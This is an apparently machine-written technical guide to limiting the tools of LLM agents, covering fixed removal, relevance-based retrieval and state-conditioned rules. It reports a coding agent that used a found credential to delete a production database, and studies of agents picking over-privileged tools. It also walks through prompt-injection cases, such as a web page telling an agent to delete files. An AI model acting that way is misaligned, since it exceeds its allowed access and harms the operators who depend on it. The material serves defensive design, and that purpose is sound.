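# Restricting the tools of LLM agents: fixed removal, retrieval by task and rules that depend on state

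## How an agent gets its tools, and what can go wrong

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop with other software. The model reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until the task is complete. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it. The software gives the model only the tool's name, a text description and a parameter schema, which is a formal list of the function's arguments. Tools let a model search a mailbox, query a database or pay out money. Their number has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for a single protocol.

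An agent's operator can limit its tools in three ways. Fixed removal takes a tool and the credentials behind it out of the agent's inventory for every task. The inventory is the full set of tools installed for the agent, whether or not the model currently sees them. Task retrieval chooses which tools to describe to the model by their relevance to the request or the current subtask. State-conditioned restriction computes at each step which tools or calls are admissible. A tool or call is admissible if the current situation meets every precondition and authorization the policy names, where a precondition is a fact that must hold before the software may show or run a tool. The computation uses the task state, the policy, evidence (the record that supports a fact, with its origin), authority (permission from someone entitled to grant it, for a stated action and scope) and freshness (whether the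 fact or permission still holds when the call runs).

### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes an exchange in five steps, and other vendors' systems follow much the same pattern. The operator's program first sends the model the conversation and the tool descriptions. OpenAI puts these descriptions in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the prompt, so they take up context and count as input tokens like any other text. The model then produces either an ordinary reply or a call, which is structured output containing a tool's name and arguments. The call has no effect outside the model until the dispatcher, the software that receives the call and runs or refuses it, executes the function and adds the result to the conversation. The program sends the longer conversation back, and the model replies or makes another call.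 One response may contain several calls, and the dispatcher has to handle each of them.

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's customer-service agent to ask for a refund. The model emits a call to the tool find_order with the order number as its argument. The dispatcher queries the order database and returns the record as text. The model doesn't have the delivery date until it receives this record.

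Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives only a tool's schema and any result that comes back, not the code, so it can't directly check that a tool called read_calendar reads only the calendar. The operator usually stands between request and action, but some tools, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers and have usually finished before the operator's program sees the response. For those tools, the operator's main decision is whether to enable them.

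*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an agent's context as the system prompt, the user's request, and the earlier tool calls and their results. The agent passes all of this to the model as one text at every step. Any part of that text can influence the next call, including a paragraph that a stranger wrote on a web page.

### What the model sees, what the software runs, what the credentials allow

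The visible set is the tools described to the model at a given step. The callable set is the tools the software will run if the model calls them at that step. The two sets are the same only if the software is built to make them match.

The tools a program describes to the model can differ from the tools it will run. OpenAI's sample dispatcher compares the name in a call with the functions the program knows and raises an error for any other name. It therefore accepts any tool the program can run, including tools the model wasn't shown on this turn. A program that described 8 of its 40 tools and used such a lookup would still run the other 32 if the model produced their names, which it could pick up from an earlier turn or from text an attacker had planted. The model can also see more tools than it may call. With the setting allowed_tools, an operator leaves the whole list in the prompt, where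 unchanged text is cheaper to cache, and restricts the model's calls to a subset of it.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, treat a visible tool as temporary authority, and count every risky tool that is visible but not currently authorized as unauthorized exposure. They state that their defence depends on the serving software allowing calls only to visible tools, so that the model cannot reach a hidden tool by naming it. Without that enforcement, hiding a tool only makes a call to it less likely.

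The tools in the callable set work through credentials, meaning keys, tokens and accounts. The receiving system checks the credential and has no information about what the model saw. A static API key works for anyone who holds it, as Surapani and colleagues point out, and the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. Tokens under OAuth, the common standard for delegating access to an account, are narrower, but a permission such as email.send still doesn't restrict the recipient or the content. In the illustrative shop, find_order might only read, while the database account it uses can also write. Deleting a refund tool from the list would not reduce that account's permissions.

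Operators can make one of these layers depend on another. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard through which servers offer tools to agents, allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

Least privilege is one of eight design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) restate it for agents in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. They argue that a subject should hold only the privileges essential to its assigned task, and should lose any extra right as soon as the action that needed it is over. They pair this with complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, not just the first.

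The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary application. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions at installation. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to reach that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs nothing else in the user's session. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different privileges, and no developer could have listed either set beforehand. Current agents, as Kim and colleagues describe them, instead run with full access to all their tools and data and can call any tool at any time.

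A confused deputy is a component that holds legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Suppose the shop's agent may issue refunds, and a customer talks it into refunding somebody else's order. The customer hasn't stolen a password, but the payment system receives a valid credential from the shop's agent and pays. Surapani and colleagues therefore ask at each call whether the right person authorized that particular action, since possession of a credential does not settle this.

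In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent news, and the agent's web search returns an attacker's page with a hidden instruction to delete all files on the user's system. The agent may comply if it has a tool that runs system commands. The weakness is structural, because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Surapani and colleagues therefore class injection as a way around authorization, a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content causes the agent to misuse the user's authority.

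A well-trained model will often ignore such a passage. But an agent that summarizes an email doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete mail. Iyer and Babu observe that if those tools are available while the agent reads a hostile message, the defence depends on whether the model refuses to use them. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that it is unwise to rely on this alone, because a monitor that blocks 99% of unauthorized requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to find. They also note that a simple filter would struggle to identify attacks, because agents legitimately follow some instructions they read, such as those in tool documentation. An attack differs from these in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

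### Eight failures

An operator who restricts tools has eight failures to consider. Some occur without an attacker, and a badly designed restriction can cause the second of the eight.

1. The model chooses the wrong tool from a crowded list. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, included near-duplicates such as search_emails and search_email_ids among the 100 synthetic tools of their test for this reason. OpenAI suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, and calls the figure a soft suggestion.
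2. The needed tool is missing. A shortlist may omit it, or a rule may refuse it. Over-blocking is the withholding or refusal of a tool that the legitimate task needs.
3. The model uses the right tool too early. To move a dentist appointment, an agent needs update_event, but the call makes no sense until search_events has returned the identifier of the appointment.
4. An injected instruction produces a call to a harmful tool, as when the news page triggers the deletion of files.
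5. The model uses a more powerful tool than the task needs. It might answer a question about one day's appointments through a workspace-wide tool that also opens email and files.
6. A permitted tool receives harmful arguments. A user asks for a news summary by email, and a phishing link from an attacker's page ends up in the body. Sending the email was the task, so the choice of tool was correct. OpenAI's guide suggests one partial remedy, which is to keep known arguments out of the model's hands: a submit_refund function can take no parameters and get the order number from the program.
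7. Somebody forges an authorization. If a rule requires a confirmed recipient, and the software lets the text of an incoming email set that fact to true, the attacker has opened the gate from outside. Iyer and Babu report that their own defence collapses under this condition.
8. A permission has expired, or events have overtaken it. As an illustration, a manager at the shop approves a refund, a colleague pays it by another route, and the agent then acts on the approval and pays a second time.

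In failure 5, the agent completes the task using only tools it is allowed to use, but chooses a more powerful one than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each had three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any one of which could complete the task. They counted a choice as over-privileged when the agent took a stronger tool while a sufficient weaker one remained untried. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. The weaker tools returned a temporary error at first, such as a lost connection, and these errors strongly affected which tool the agent chose. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after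 trying two in 35.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the same scenarios on eight models. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three tools go through the normal personnel process, with its validation and audit log, while the other three include a direct write to the database and an update of every corporate directory with master credentials. Labelling each tool with its privilege level cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a stronger tool until each weaker one had failed once, even though retrying any of the weaker tools would have worked. The original measure does not count these late escalations, so it probably understates the problem. Both studies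 used simulated tools and tested models that now have successors, so they are better evidence that the failure exists than of how often a new agent would commit it.

### The refund example

In the shop example, the agent has 60 tools. Fixed removal takes out the 20 that no customer-service task needs, leaving 40. When the customer asks for a refund, task retrieval selects 8 of those: find_order, verify_customer, check_refund_policy, request_approval, issue_refund, send_message, cancel_order and update_address. A state rule then allows only find_order, verify_customer and check_refund_policy at the first step. The other 5 either change something outside the conversation or depend on facts that haven't been established yet.

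The shop's policy allows issue_refund only if the customer is verified, the delivery was at most 30 days ago, the amount has been approved, and that approval is at most 10 minutes old. Any reasonable search by relevance would return issue_refund for a refund request, even though at the first step the agent has no information about whether these conditions are met. Because the approval expires, a refund can be allowed when the model reads its list of tools but no longer allowed when the dispatcher receives the call.

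## Removing tools permanently

The operator carries out fixed removal once, before the agent handles any request. The work has four steps.

1. List every tool with the effects it can cause: read data, change it, send something outside, pay, delete, run code. Next to each tool, note its credential and everything that credential permits.
2. Write down the tasks the agent should support, and mark the tools that none of them needs.
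3. Remove the marked tools, and revoke or narrow the credentials behind them.
4. Take each effect the agent must never cause, and look for a way to cause it with the tools and credentials that remain.

The six effects in step 1 suit a shop's agent, but a coding agent needs a longer list. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) uses ten classes of effects for a coding agent, including starting another agent and scheduling a later action. These two are easy to overlook because the call does no immediate harm.

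### From 60 tools to 40

In the example shop, the operator marks 20 of the 60 tools for removal. Seven handle stock and suppliers, five handle staff and payroll, four are for marketing, three administer the database, and one runs scripts on the server. After removing them, the operator goes through the forbidden effects one by one. All entries in this table are invented.

| Forbidden effect | A tool the shop removed | Route that remains | Remedy |
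|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole customer list | export_customers | build_report accepts any database query | An account that can read order totals only |
| Delete records | delete_customer | A query in build_report can contain a delete command | The same account, without write access |
| Change prices | set_price | The database account behind find_order can write | A read-only account |
| Send customer data outside | send_message_bulk | send_message accepts any address | The program fills in the address from the order |
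| Pay anyone but the customer | pay_supplier | The payment key allows transfers to any account | A key that can only refund an original payment |
| Run code | run_script | None, once the script server's key is gone | None needed |

Some routes are easier for the model to use than others. It can write a delete command directly into build_report. It can't use the write access behind find_order unless the function has a bug or the key leaks, but the fix takes so little work that the shop has no reason to wait for either. The route through send_message needs two tools, one to read the data and one to send it, so an operator who looked at each tool separately would miss it.

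### Why the check follows effects

Takashita first compared checking for names with checking for effects in an ordinary program. A trading application had a test that searched the source of its AI module for forbidden strings such as place_order. That string occurred nowhere in the code. The functions that placed and sold orders were named _place and sell_qty, which were not on the list. Takashita then planted eight holes in a copy of the application, including a call under a different name and a call through a helper function. The string search caught two of them, while a program that traced every chain of calls from the entry points to the dangerous functions caught all eight.

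The tracing program also had gaps. On a second application, it at first reported three exposed functions that could reach a dangerous capability when there were 11, because it ignored one kind of message between processes and one way of writing an import. Takashita wrote the applications, the checker and the planted holes, so the score of eight out of eight is a demonstration rather than an independent test.

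An agent's list of tools has the same weakness when it includes a shell, which runs whatever command the model writes. Takashita had a commercial coding agent list the tools available to it in one session and sort them into the ten effect classes. The agent saw 43 of the 143 tools at the start and could load the other 100 through a search. The 43 visible tools already covered all ten classes, although Takashita had expected the hidden ones to add new effects.

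Takashita then calculated, for each class of effect, what would happen if every named tool with that effect were removed and the shell were left in place. Five of the ten effects would remain reachable through the shell: writing files, starting processes, reaching the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets stored in the environment. The other five would no longer be reachable: changing an external service, publishing, contacting a person, starting another agent and scheduling a later action. Each of these needed a credential that the shell didn't have, so removing the named tools would not have blocked them if the shell had held those credentials.

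Removing only the shell achieved even less. It prevented only the reading of secrets, because the named tools could still produce every other effect. An operator who wants to stop such an agent from changing the repository therefore has to remove both the repository tools and the shell, or deny both write access to it.

These counts describe a single session, and another agent would produce different numbers. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, and the inventory didn't cover the permission settings that can block individual calls. Whatever the counts, any general-purpose tool can replace the specific tools an operator has removed.

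### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it met a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem itself by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and the deletion took nine seconds.

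The agent got the permission it needed from a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, writes that the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's entire API, including the deletion of volumes, and that Railway had given no warning of this.

Railway largely agrees. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token covered the entire account, the broadest scope Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, down to a single environment in one project, but the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

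The agent sent the deletion request with cURL, a standard command-line program for contacting web services, so removing a tool such as delete_database from its list would have changed nothing. Removing the shell would have prevented this, but a coding agent uses its shell for much of its ordinary work. A token that worked only in the staging environment would probably have kept the agent from reaching the production volume while still letting it do its job. In Takashita's session, a missing credential blocked changes to external services, but at PocketOS the credential was in a file the agent could read. An inventory of effects therefore has to include every credential the agent can find, not just those the operator meant to give it.

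Written rules didn't prevent the deletion either. When Crane later asked the agent about it, the agent replied that it had "violated every principle I was given". A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the deletion itself supports Techzine's conclusion that security rules in prompts are not enforceable controls.

Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, but Abdelwahab and ITPro report that Railway later restored the database. Techzine's article may describe the situation before the recovery. Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, so that customers can undo them. The delay reduces the harm an excessive permission can cause, but the permission remains.

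Predefined tools constrain an agent only if it has no other way to access the same system. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's server for agents, arguing that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The incident is a counterexample to this argument, because the agent bypassed the safeguards in Railway's dashboard by calling the underlying interface directly.

### Finding out which tools the tasks need

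Usage logs can mislead when choosing which tools to remove, because an agent may often use a tool it doesn't need. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an operations assistant that had 47 tools and was asked to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. The agent used its terminal to search the logs in 31% of runs, so the terminal would seem necessary from a count of calls. When the researchers removed it, the agent read copies of the logs through a cloud-storage tool, and its success rate did not measurably change. Removing the cloud-storage tool cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

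A better test is therefore to remove a tool and measure whether the agent still completes the task. Luo and colleagues define a tool's necessity as a difference between two probabilities:

necessity = P(success with the tool available) − P(success with the tool removed)

The task and the other available tools are the same in both terms. This matters when two tools do the same job, because each looks unnecessary while the other is present. An operator who tested each one separately and then removed both would break the task, so the final list needs to be tested as a whole.

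Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, ran a small experiment of this kind on 25 software-repair tasks. Their agent could consult three read-only sources: system logs, developers' chat messages and an issue tracker. They had each of two models attempt every task once with all three sources, once with only the logs and once with none.

| Model | All three sources | Logs only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
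| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8 of 25 solved | 9 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 25 solved | 9 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

Removing the chat and the issue tracker did not reduce success. When the logs were also removed, three fewer tasks succeeded with one model and four fewer with the other. Differences that small could be due to chance, even though Iskandar and Gamez report that the totals were consistent when they repeated the tasks.

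They also propose a measure that doesn't require removing any tools, called marginal tool utility. It is how much a single call changes the probability of success, given all the calls before it. Estimating that probability directly would take many repeated runs, so they had another model, GPT-5.4, judge only whether each call had helped. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the judge rated 52 log queries useful and 27 not useful. The figures were 7 and 42 for the chat, and 23 and 53 for the issue tracker. As in the removal experiment, the logs were the source that mattered.

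Tool efficiency, their second measure, is the share of useful calls in a run. When only the logs were available, average efficiency rose from 0.36 to 0.72 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Total calls to these sources fell by more than half with both models. The experiment did not cover tools that make changes, because the researchers expected the agent to fail without them. It therefore supports removing distracting sources, but gives little guidance on the tools that can do the most damage.

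PRISM does cover such tools. Luo and colleagues used 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks, and classed 39% of the tools as high-risk. They reset a simulated environment before each run and changed the tool mask, the list of tools switched on or off. Testing every mask would be impossible because M tools allow 2^M masks, so they made 512 runs per benchmark and trained a model on the results to predict whether a task would succeed under a given mask. When choosing runs, they favoured masks where the prediction was uncertain, where many high-risk tools were on, and where few tools were on overall.

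The predictions were correct for 88.7% of masks that removed one or two tools, compared with 66.8% for a method based on how often the agent called each tool. Accuracy fell to 81.4% for masks that kept only 20–40% of the tools. The 81.4% figure matters to operators because strict removal leaves a share of tools in that range.

PRISM then groups the tasks into roles, each with its own list. The researchers chose the lists to keep success high and the blast radius low. They define blast radius as the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from one compromised tool, through chains in which each tool's output can serve as the next one's input. The average list shrank from 45.7 tools to 9.9, and the blast radius fell from 100% to 15.9%. Success was 78.2%, against 79.4% with every tool available, a difference that was not statistically significant.

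They also ran 486 prompt-injection cases. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of them with full access, in 20.5% under Progent, a system of hand-written privilege policies, and in 6.1% under PRISM. The four models in these tests, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the simulated tools returned less varied results than real ones would, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute rates. A tool can also look unnecessary in any such test if it is needed only for a rare task that is missing from the sample, which at the shop might be a dispute with a card company that comes up twice a year.

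Developers who have shortened their agents' tool lists mostly report gains in speed and accuracy. GitHub cut the default tools of Copilot Chat, its coding assistant in the editor VS Code, from 40 to 13, and reports higher success on two coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GitHub puts the gain at 2 to 5 percentage points, according to Dicki (2025) in *GitHub Copilot Enhances Efficiency by Streamlining Tool Usage*. At the same time, GitHub introduced two systems that choose tools by relevance, so the shorter list may not account for the whole gain.

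GitHub replaced the specialised tools of Copilot's code reviewer with the general search and viewing tools from its command-line agent. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that the change harmed reviews until the developers adapted the workflow to the new tools. GitHub's *Copilot code review analysis depth and efficiency updates* (2026) puts the eventual cost saving at about 20%. Instructions written for one set of tools may not suit another, so an operator should also retest them after removing tools.

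### Instructions and training as alternatives to removal

If an operator keeps a powerful tool available for emergencies, the model may not avoid it the rest of the time. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, many models chose stronger tools than they needed. Qwen3-8B did so in 87.1% of the scenarios where the stronger tool skipped a validation or approval step, but in 37.4% of those where it affected more users or systems than the task required.

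The researchers tried three remedies. The first was ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It reduced one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Choosing the weakest sufficient tool for a harmless request is evidently a different skill from refusing a harmful one.

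The second remedy was a prompt instruction to prefer minimal privileges and to retry at the same level before using anything stronger. This lowered the rate, but by less once the weaker tools had returned errors. The third was training the model to choose weaker tools, first with example runs and then with rewards for completing tasks with those tools. It reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests. In both the training and the test, the weaker tools failed on the first call and worked on the second, so the model may partly have learned that pattern, which is more regular than real failures.

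Even after training to avoid unnecessarily strong tools, Qwen3-8B used one in more than a quarter of the scenarios. Removing the stronger tools would have brought the rate to zero without making any task impossible, since the researchers had made sure that the weaker ones were sufficient. In a real inventory the weaker tools are sometimes insufficient, so operators have to test whether they are enough.

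### One list for every task

Fixed removal requires no judgement while the agent is running. An auditor can compare the installed tools and credentials with an approved list without reading conversations, and no injected instruction can restore a payment key that the operator has revoked. These advantages last only while the tools and credentials stay the same. A server that offers tools to an agent can add new ones, so the operator should install tools by name from an approved list. The operator should also repeat the check of effects whenever a tool or credential changes.

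The main limit of permanent removal is that one list has to serve every task, so a tool needed for any supported task stays available during all the others. In the illustrative shop, issue_refund is among the 40 remaining tools because customers ask for refunds, so the agent also has it while answering a question about opening hours. Removal also can't prevent misuse of a tool during a task that needs it. The injections that still succeeded under PRISM were mostly in tasks that required permission to change something.

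The usual reply is to divide the work among several agents with shorter tool lists. The shop could have one agent that looks up orders, another that issues refunds and a third that manages customer accounts. PRISM's roles give some idea of the drawbacks. PRISM sorted tasks into about seven roles and assigned each new task to a role from its description alone, before the agent called any tool. It chose the right role 94.6% of the time, and perfect assignment would have raised success by only 0.8 percentage points. In the 6.8% of sessions where the choice was uncertain, the agent received only the tools that the two most likely roles shared and had to ask the user for any others. But Luo and colleagues tested only single agents and did not study how privileges combine when agents work together.

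That combination can undo the separation. Suppose the shop's order agent reads a message containing a planted instruction and passes a request to the refund agent, which pays. The order agent never had issue_refund, but it caused a refund, and the refund agent acted as a confused deputy. In the inventory of effects, being able to request a refund has to count as being able to issue one, unless the refund agent checks each request against records that the order agent can't alter. Passing only an order number instead of free text would also leave less room for planted instructions.

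Agents can also multiply without limit if they can start other agents with the same tools. Takashita models this as a population in which each agent attempts to start b others and the software approves each attempt with probability p. The average number of new agents per agent is then b × p. If this average is at most 1, the population eventually dies out, and above 1 it can grow without limit. In simulations with eight attempts per agent, no population reached 100,000 agents when the average was 0.9, but 21% did when it was 1.1. At an average of 1.1, the software still refused about 86% of attempts. The model assumes that approvals are independent of each other, which might not be true of real software. A fixed cap on the total number of agents limits the population at any approval rate, and the operator can set it in advance along with the list of tools.

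## Retrieving tools by relevance to the task

After fixed removal, the agent in the shop example still has 40 tools for every task. Task retrieval narrows that list for each request. Developers use it mainly to save context and to keep models from picking the wrong tool out of a long list. As a side effect, it can also hide dangerous tools from an agent that doesn't need them.

### How embedding retrieval works

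The usual method compares embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with related meanings vectors that are close together. Retrieval then takes five steps.

1. The software joins each tool's name, description and parameters into one text and stores the vector of that text in an index. It repeats this step only when a tool changes.
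2. When a request arrives, the same model turns the request into a vector.
3. The software compares the request's vector q with each tool's vector t and ranks the tools by the cosine of the angle between them: similarity(q, t) = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|). A higher value means that the two texts are closer in meaning.
4. A second model, called a reranker, reads the request together with each of the leading candidates and reorders them. Reading both texts at once is more accurate but slower, so the reranker handles only a shortlist.
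5. The software describes the first k tools to the agent's model.

Suppose a customer of the example shop writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for their money back. The ranking might look like this, with invented scores.

| Rank | Tool | Similarity | Needed for the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | issue_refund | 0.81 | Yes |
| 2 | check_refund_policy | 0.78 | Yes |
| 3 | cancel_order | 0.66 | No |
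| 4 | find_order | 0.63 | Yes |
| 5 | send_message | 0.49 | No |
| 6 | request_approval | 0.44 | Yes |
| 7 | update_address | 0.40 | No |
| 8 | verify_customer | 0.38 | Yes |

The customer didn't mention identity checks or approvals, so the two tools that make the refund safe rank near the bottom. The agent gets every tool it needs with k = 8, but with k = 5 it would get the tool that pays the refund and not the one that verifies the customer.

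### Recall for single tools and for whole sets

Recall at k (recall@k) is the share of a task's required tools that appear among the first k tools retrieved, averaged over all test tasks. For the refund task in the table, recall@5 is 3/5, or 0.6. Complete-set recall at k is stricter because it scores a task as 1 if every required tool is among the first k and as 0 otherwise. The refund task therefore scores 0 at k = 5.

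For an agent, the stricter measure, whether retrieval finds every required tool, is usually more useful, because an agent that lacks even one of them often fails the task. If retrieval finds each required tool with probability r, and the misses are independent, it finds all n of them with probability r^n. With r = 0.95 and five tools, this is about 0.77, so nearly a quarter of such tasks would start without a tool they need.

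| Recall per tool | 1 tool needed | 3 tools | 5 tools | 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Real misses are not independent. If one vague request loses all five tools, the misses affect fewer tasks and complete-set recall rises, to at most 0.95. If the tools compete for places in the retrieved list, different tasks tend to lose different tools, so the misses affect more tasks and complete-set recall falls, but never below 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75. The estimate of 0.77 is therefore close to the worst case.

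Hong, Dong and colleagues (2026) cite such a gap in *Tools Are Not Islands*. On ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of public web services, one trained retriever had a recall@3 of 68.6% but a complete-set recall@3 of only 39.7%. Part of the difference is unavoidable because some ToolBench tasks require four or five tools, and recall@3 counts only the top three results.

### How well retrievers find tools

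Many tests of tool use skip retrieval by giving the model 10 to 20 hand-picked tools. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced such a set with retrieved tools in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, and the agents completed substantially fewer tasks. The researchers then merged more than 30 existing datasets into ToolRet, a benchmark with 7,615 tasks and 43,215 tools.

The best off-the-shelf retriever in March 2025, NV-Embed-v1, scored 33.83 out of 100 on nDCG@10, a measure that is higher when required tools are ranked nearer the top. Each required tool at rank i adds 1/log2(i + 1), and the sum is divided by the highest possible sum. For a task that needs only one tool, ranking it first scores 100, third 50 and seventh 33. NV-Embed-v1's average was therefore about what a retriever would score if every task needed one tool and it always ranked that tool seventh.

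Shi and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores. First, requests share few words with the descriptions of the tools that fulfil them. For example, a customer might ask for money back, while the tool's description mentions reversing a settled transaction. A measure of text overlap was 0.06 on ToolRet, compared with 0.11 to 0.34 on ordinary search benchmarks. Second, retrievers are trained mostly on document search, where the aim is to find a passage that answers a question. The labels may also lower the scores, because a catalogue merged from so many sources probably contains usable tools that nobody marked as correct for a given task.

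Shi and colleagues released more than 200,000 examples for training retrievers on tools and report that this training clearly improved both retrieval and the number of tasks that agents then completed. In a comparison by Hong and colleagues on ToolBench, an embedding model trained on that benchmark reached a recall@5 of 68.9% and their own method reached 88.6%, compared with 41.0% for BM25, a decades-old method that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The two trained retrievers were tested on the same library they had learned from, so these results are weak evidence of how they would do on ToolRet's much broader catalogue or on a company's private tools.

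### Scoring whole sets of tools

Ordinary retrieval scores each tool separately, so it can select several similar tools and miss others that the task needs. Hong and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks for flights from Chicago to Tokyo, a hotel, the weather and a currency conversion. Most of the request is about flying, and a trained retriever gave three flight tools scores of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.87, the hotel tool 0.80, the weather tool 0.55 and the currency tool 0.32. The weather and currency tools therefore missed the top four, although the second and third flight tools added almost nothing to the first. Separate scores can't reflect this overlap.

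Their method, HYSET, scores a candidate set as a whole. The score has two parts:

score(request, set) = fit among the tools + match between the request and the set

The first part adds up a learned value for each pair of tools, and this value depends on the size of the set. Weather and currency tools occur together in 0.4% of ToolBench's two-tool tasks but in 23% of its four-tool tasks, so the pair is a more plausible choice in a larger set. The second part averages how well each tool matches the request, giving more weight to the best matches.

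Scoring every possible set from 13,860 tools would take far too long, so HYSET first picks the 15 tools that best match the request and adds 5 that are likely to complement them, based on past tasks. It then scores all 21,699 possible sets of one to five tools from these 20 and gives the agent the highest-scoring set. This takes 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 6.5 for a single pass of an ordinary embedding retriever.

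HYSET raised complete-set recall@5 to about 78%, from 70% for ToolGen, the best earlier method. Unlike the earlier methods, HYSET was also trained on feedback from running an agent on some of the tasks. To separate the two effects, Hong and colleagues tested HYSET without that feedback, where it still reached 77.0%, and ToolGen with it, where it reached only 70.9%. The benefit for finished tasks was smaller. When both methods had feedback, a judge model rated 69.7% of tasks as solved with the smaller version of HYSET and 66.9% with ToolGen, a lead of about three points, compared with almost seven for complete sets. The agent can sometimes solve a task with tools other than the labelled ones, and it can fail even when it has all the labelled ones.

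HYSET learns from records of which tools past tasks used, and ToolBench supplies about 200,000 such records. For tool categories missing from its training, complete-set recall@5 was 65.3%, and five labelled examples per category raised it to 71.4%. A shop with 40 tools will seldom need a learned method like this, because its operator can list each tool's known prerequisites and add them whenever retrieval selects that tool.

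### Letting the model search

In the methods above, software chooses the tools before the model starts work. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer tool search, in which the model looks for tools during the task. The operator marks some tools as deferred, and the model receives their full definitions only after a search finds them.

Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes two built-in kinds of search. The model writes either a regular expression, such as a pattern that matches any text containing "refund", or a plain-language query, for which BM25 ranks the tools. Both kinds search the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments. A search returns up to 5 tools by default, though the model can ask for more. A catalogue can contain up to 10,000 deferred tools. Neither kind of search uses embeddings, but operators can supply their own search function that does.

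According to figures from Anthropic, the vendor, the definitions for five common services, including GitHub and Slack, take up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work, and tool search typically cuts this by more than 85%. Anthropic also reports that models choose tools less accurately once they have more than 30 to 50. It advises operators to keep the three to five most used tools visible from the start, so that the model doesn't need to search for them.

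OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a similar feature that shows the model more by default. Developers can group functions into namespaces, such as one for customer records, and the model at first sees only each namespace's name and description. If a developer defers a single function outside any namespace, the model still sees its name and description but not its parameter schema. Deferring a payment function this way saves some tokens but does not conceal the function. Anthropic leaves deferred tools out of the initial prompt entirely.

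OpenAI offers the search in two forms. In the hosted form, OpenAI's servers search the tools that the developer listed in the request. In the client-run form, the model outputs a description of the tools needed and stops, then the developer's own program does the lookup and returns the definitions it selects. The operator can use the client-run form to leave out tools that the user isn't allowed to use.

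Searching adds a step, and it works only if the model searches when it lacks a tool and describes that tool well enough. With Anthropic's tool, a search without matches returns an empty list instead of an error, so the model may proceed as if no suitable tool exists. Both vendors recommend clear tool descriptions for this reason, and Anthropic suggests including the words that users would use.

### Retrieving again when a tool is missing

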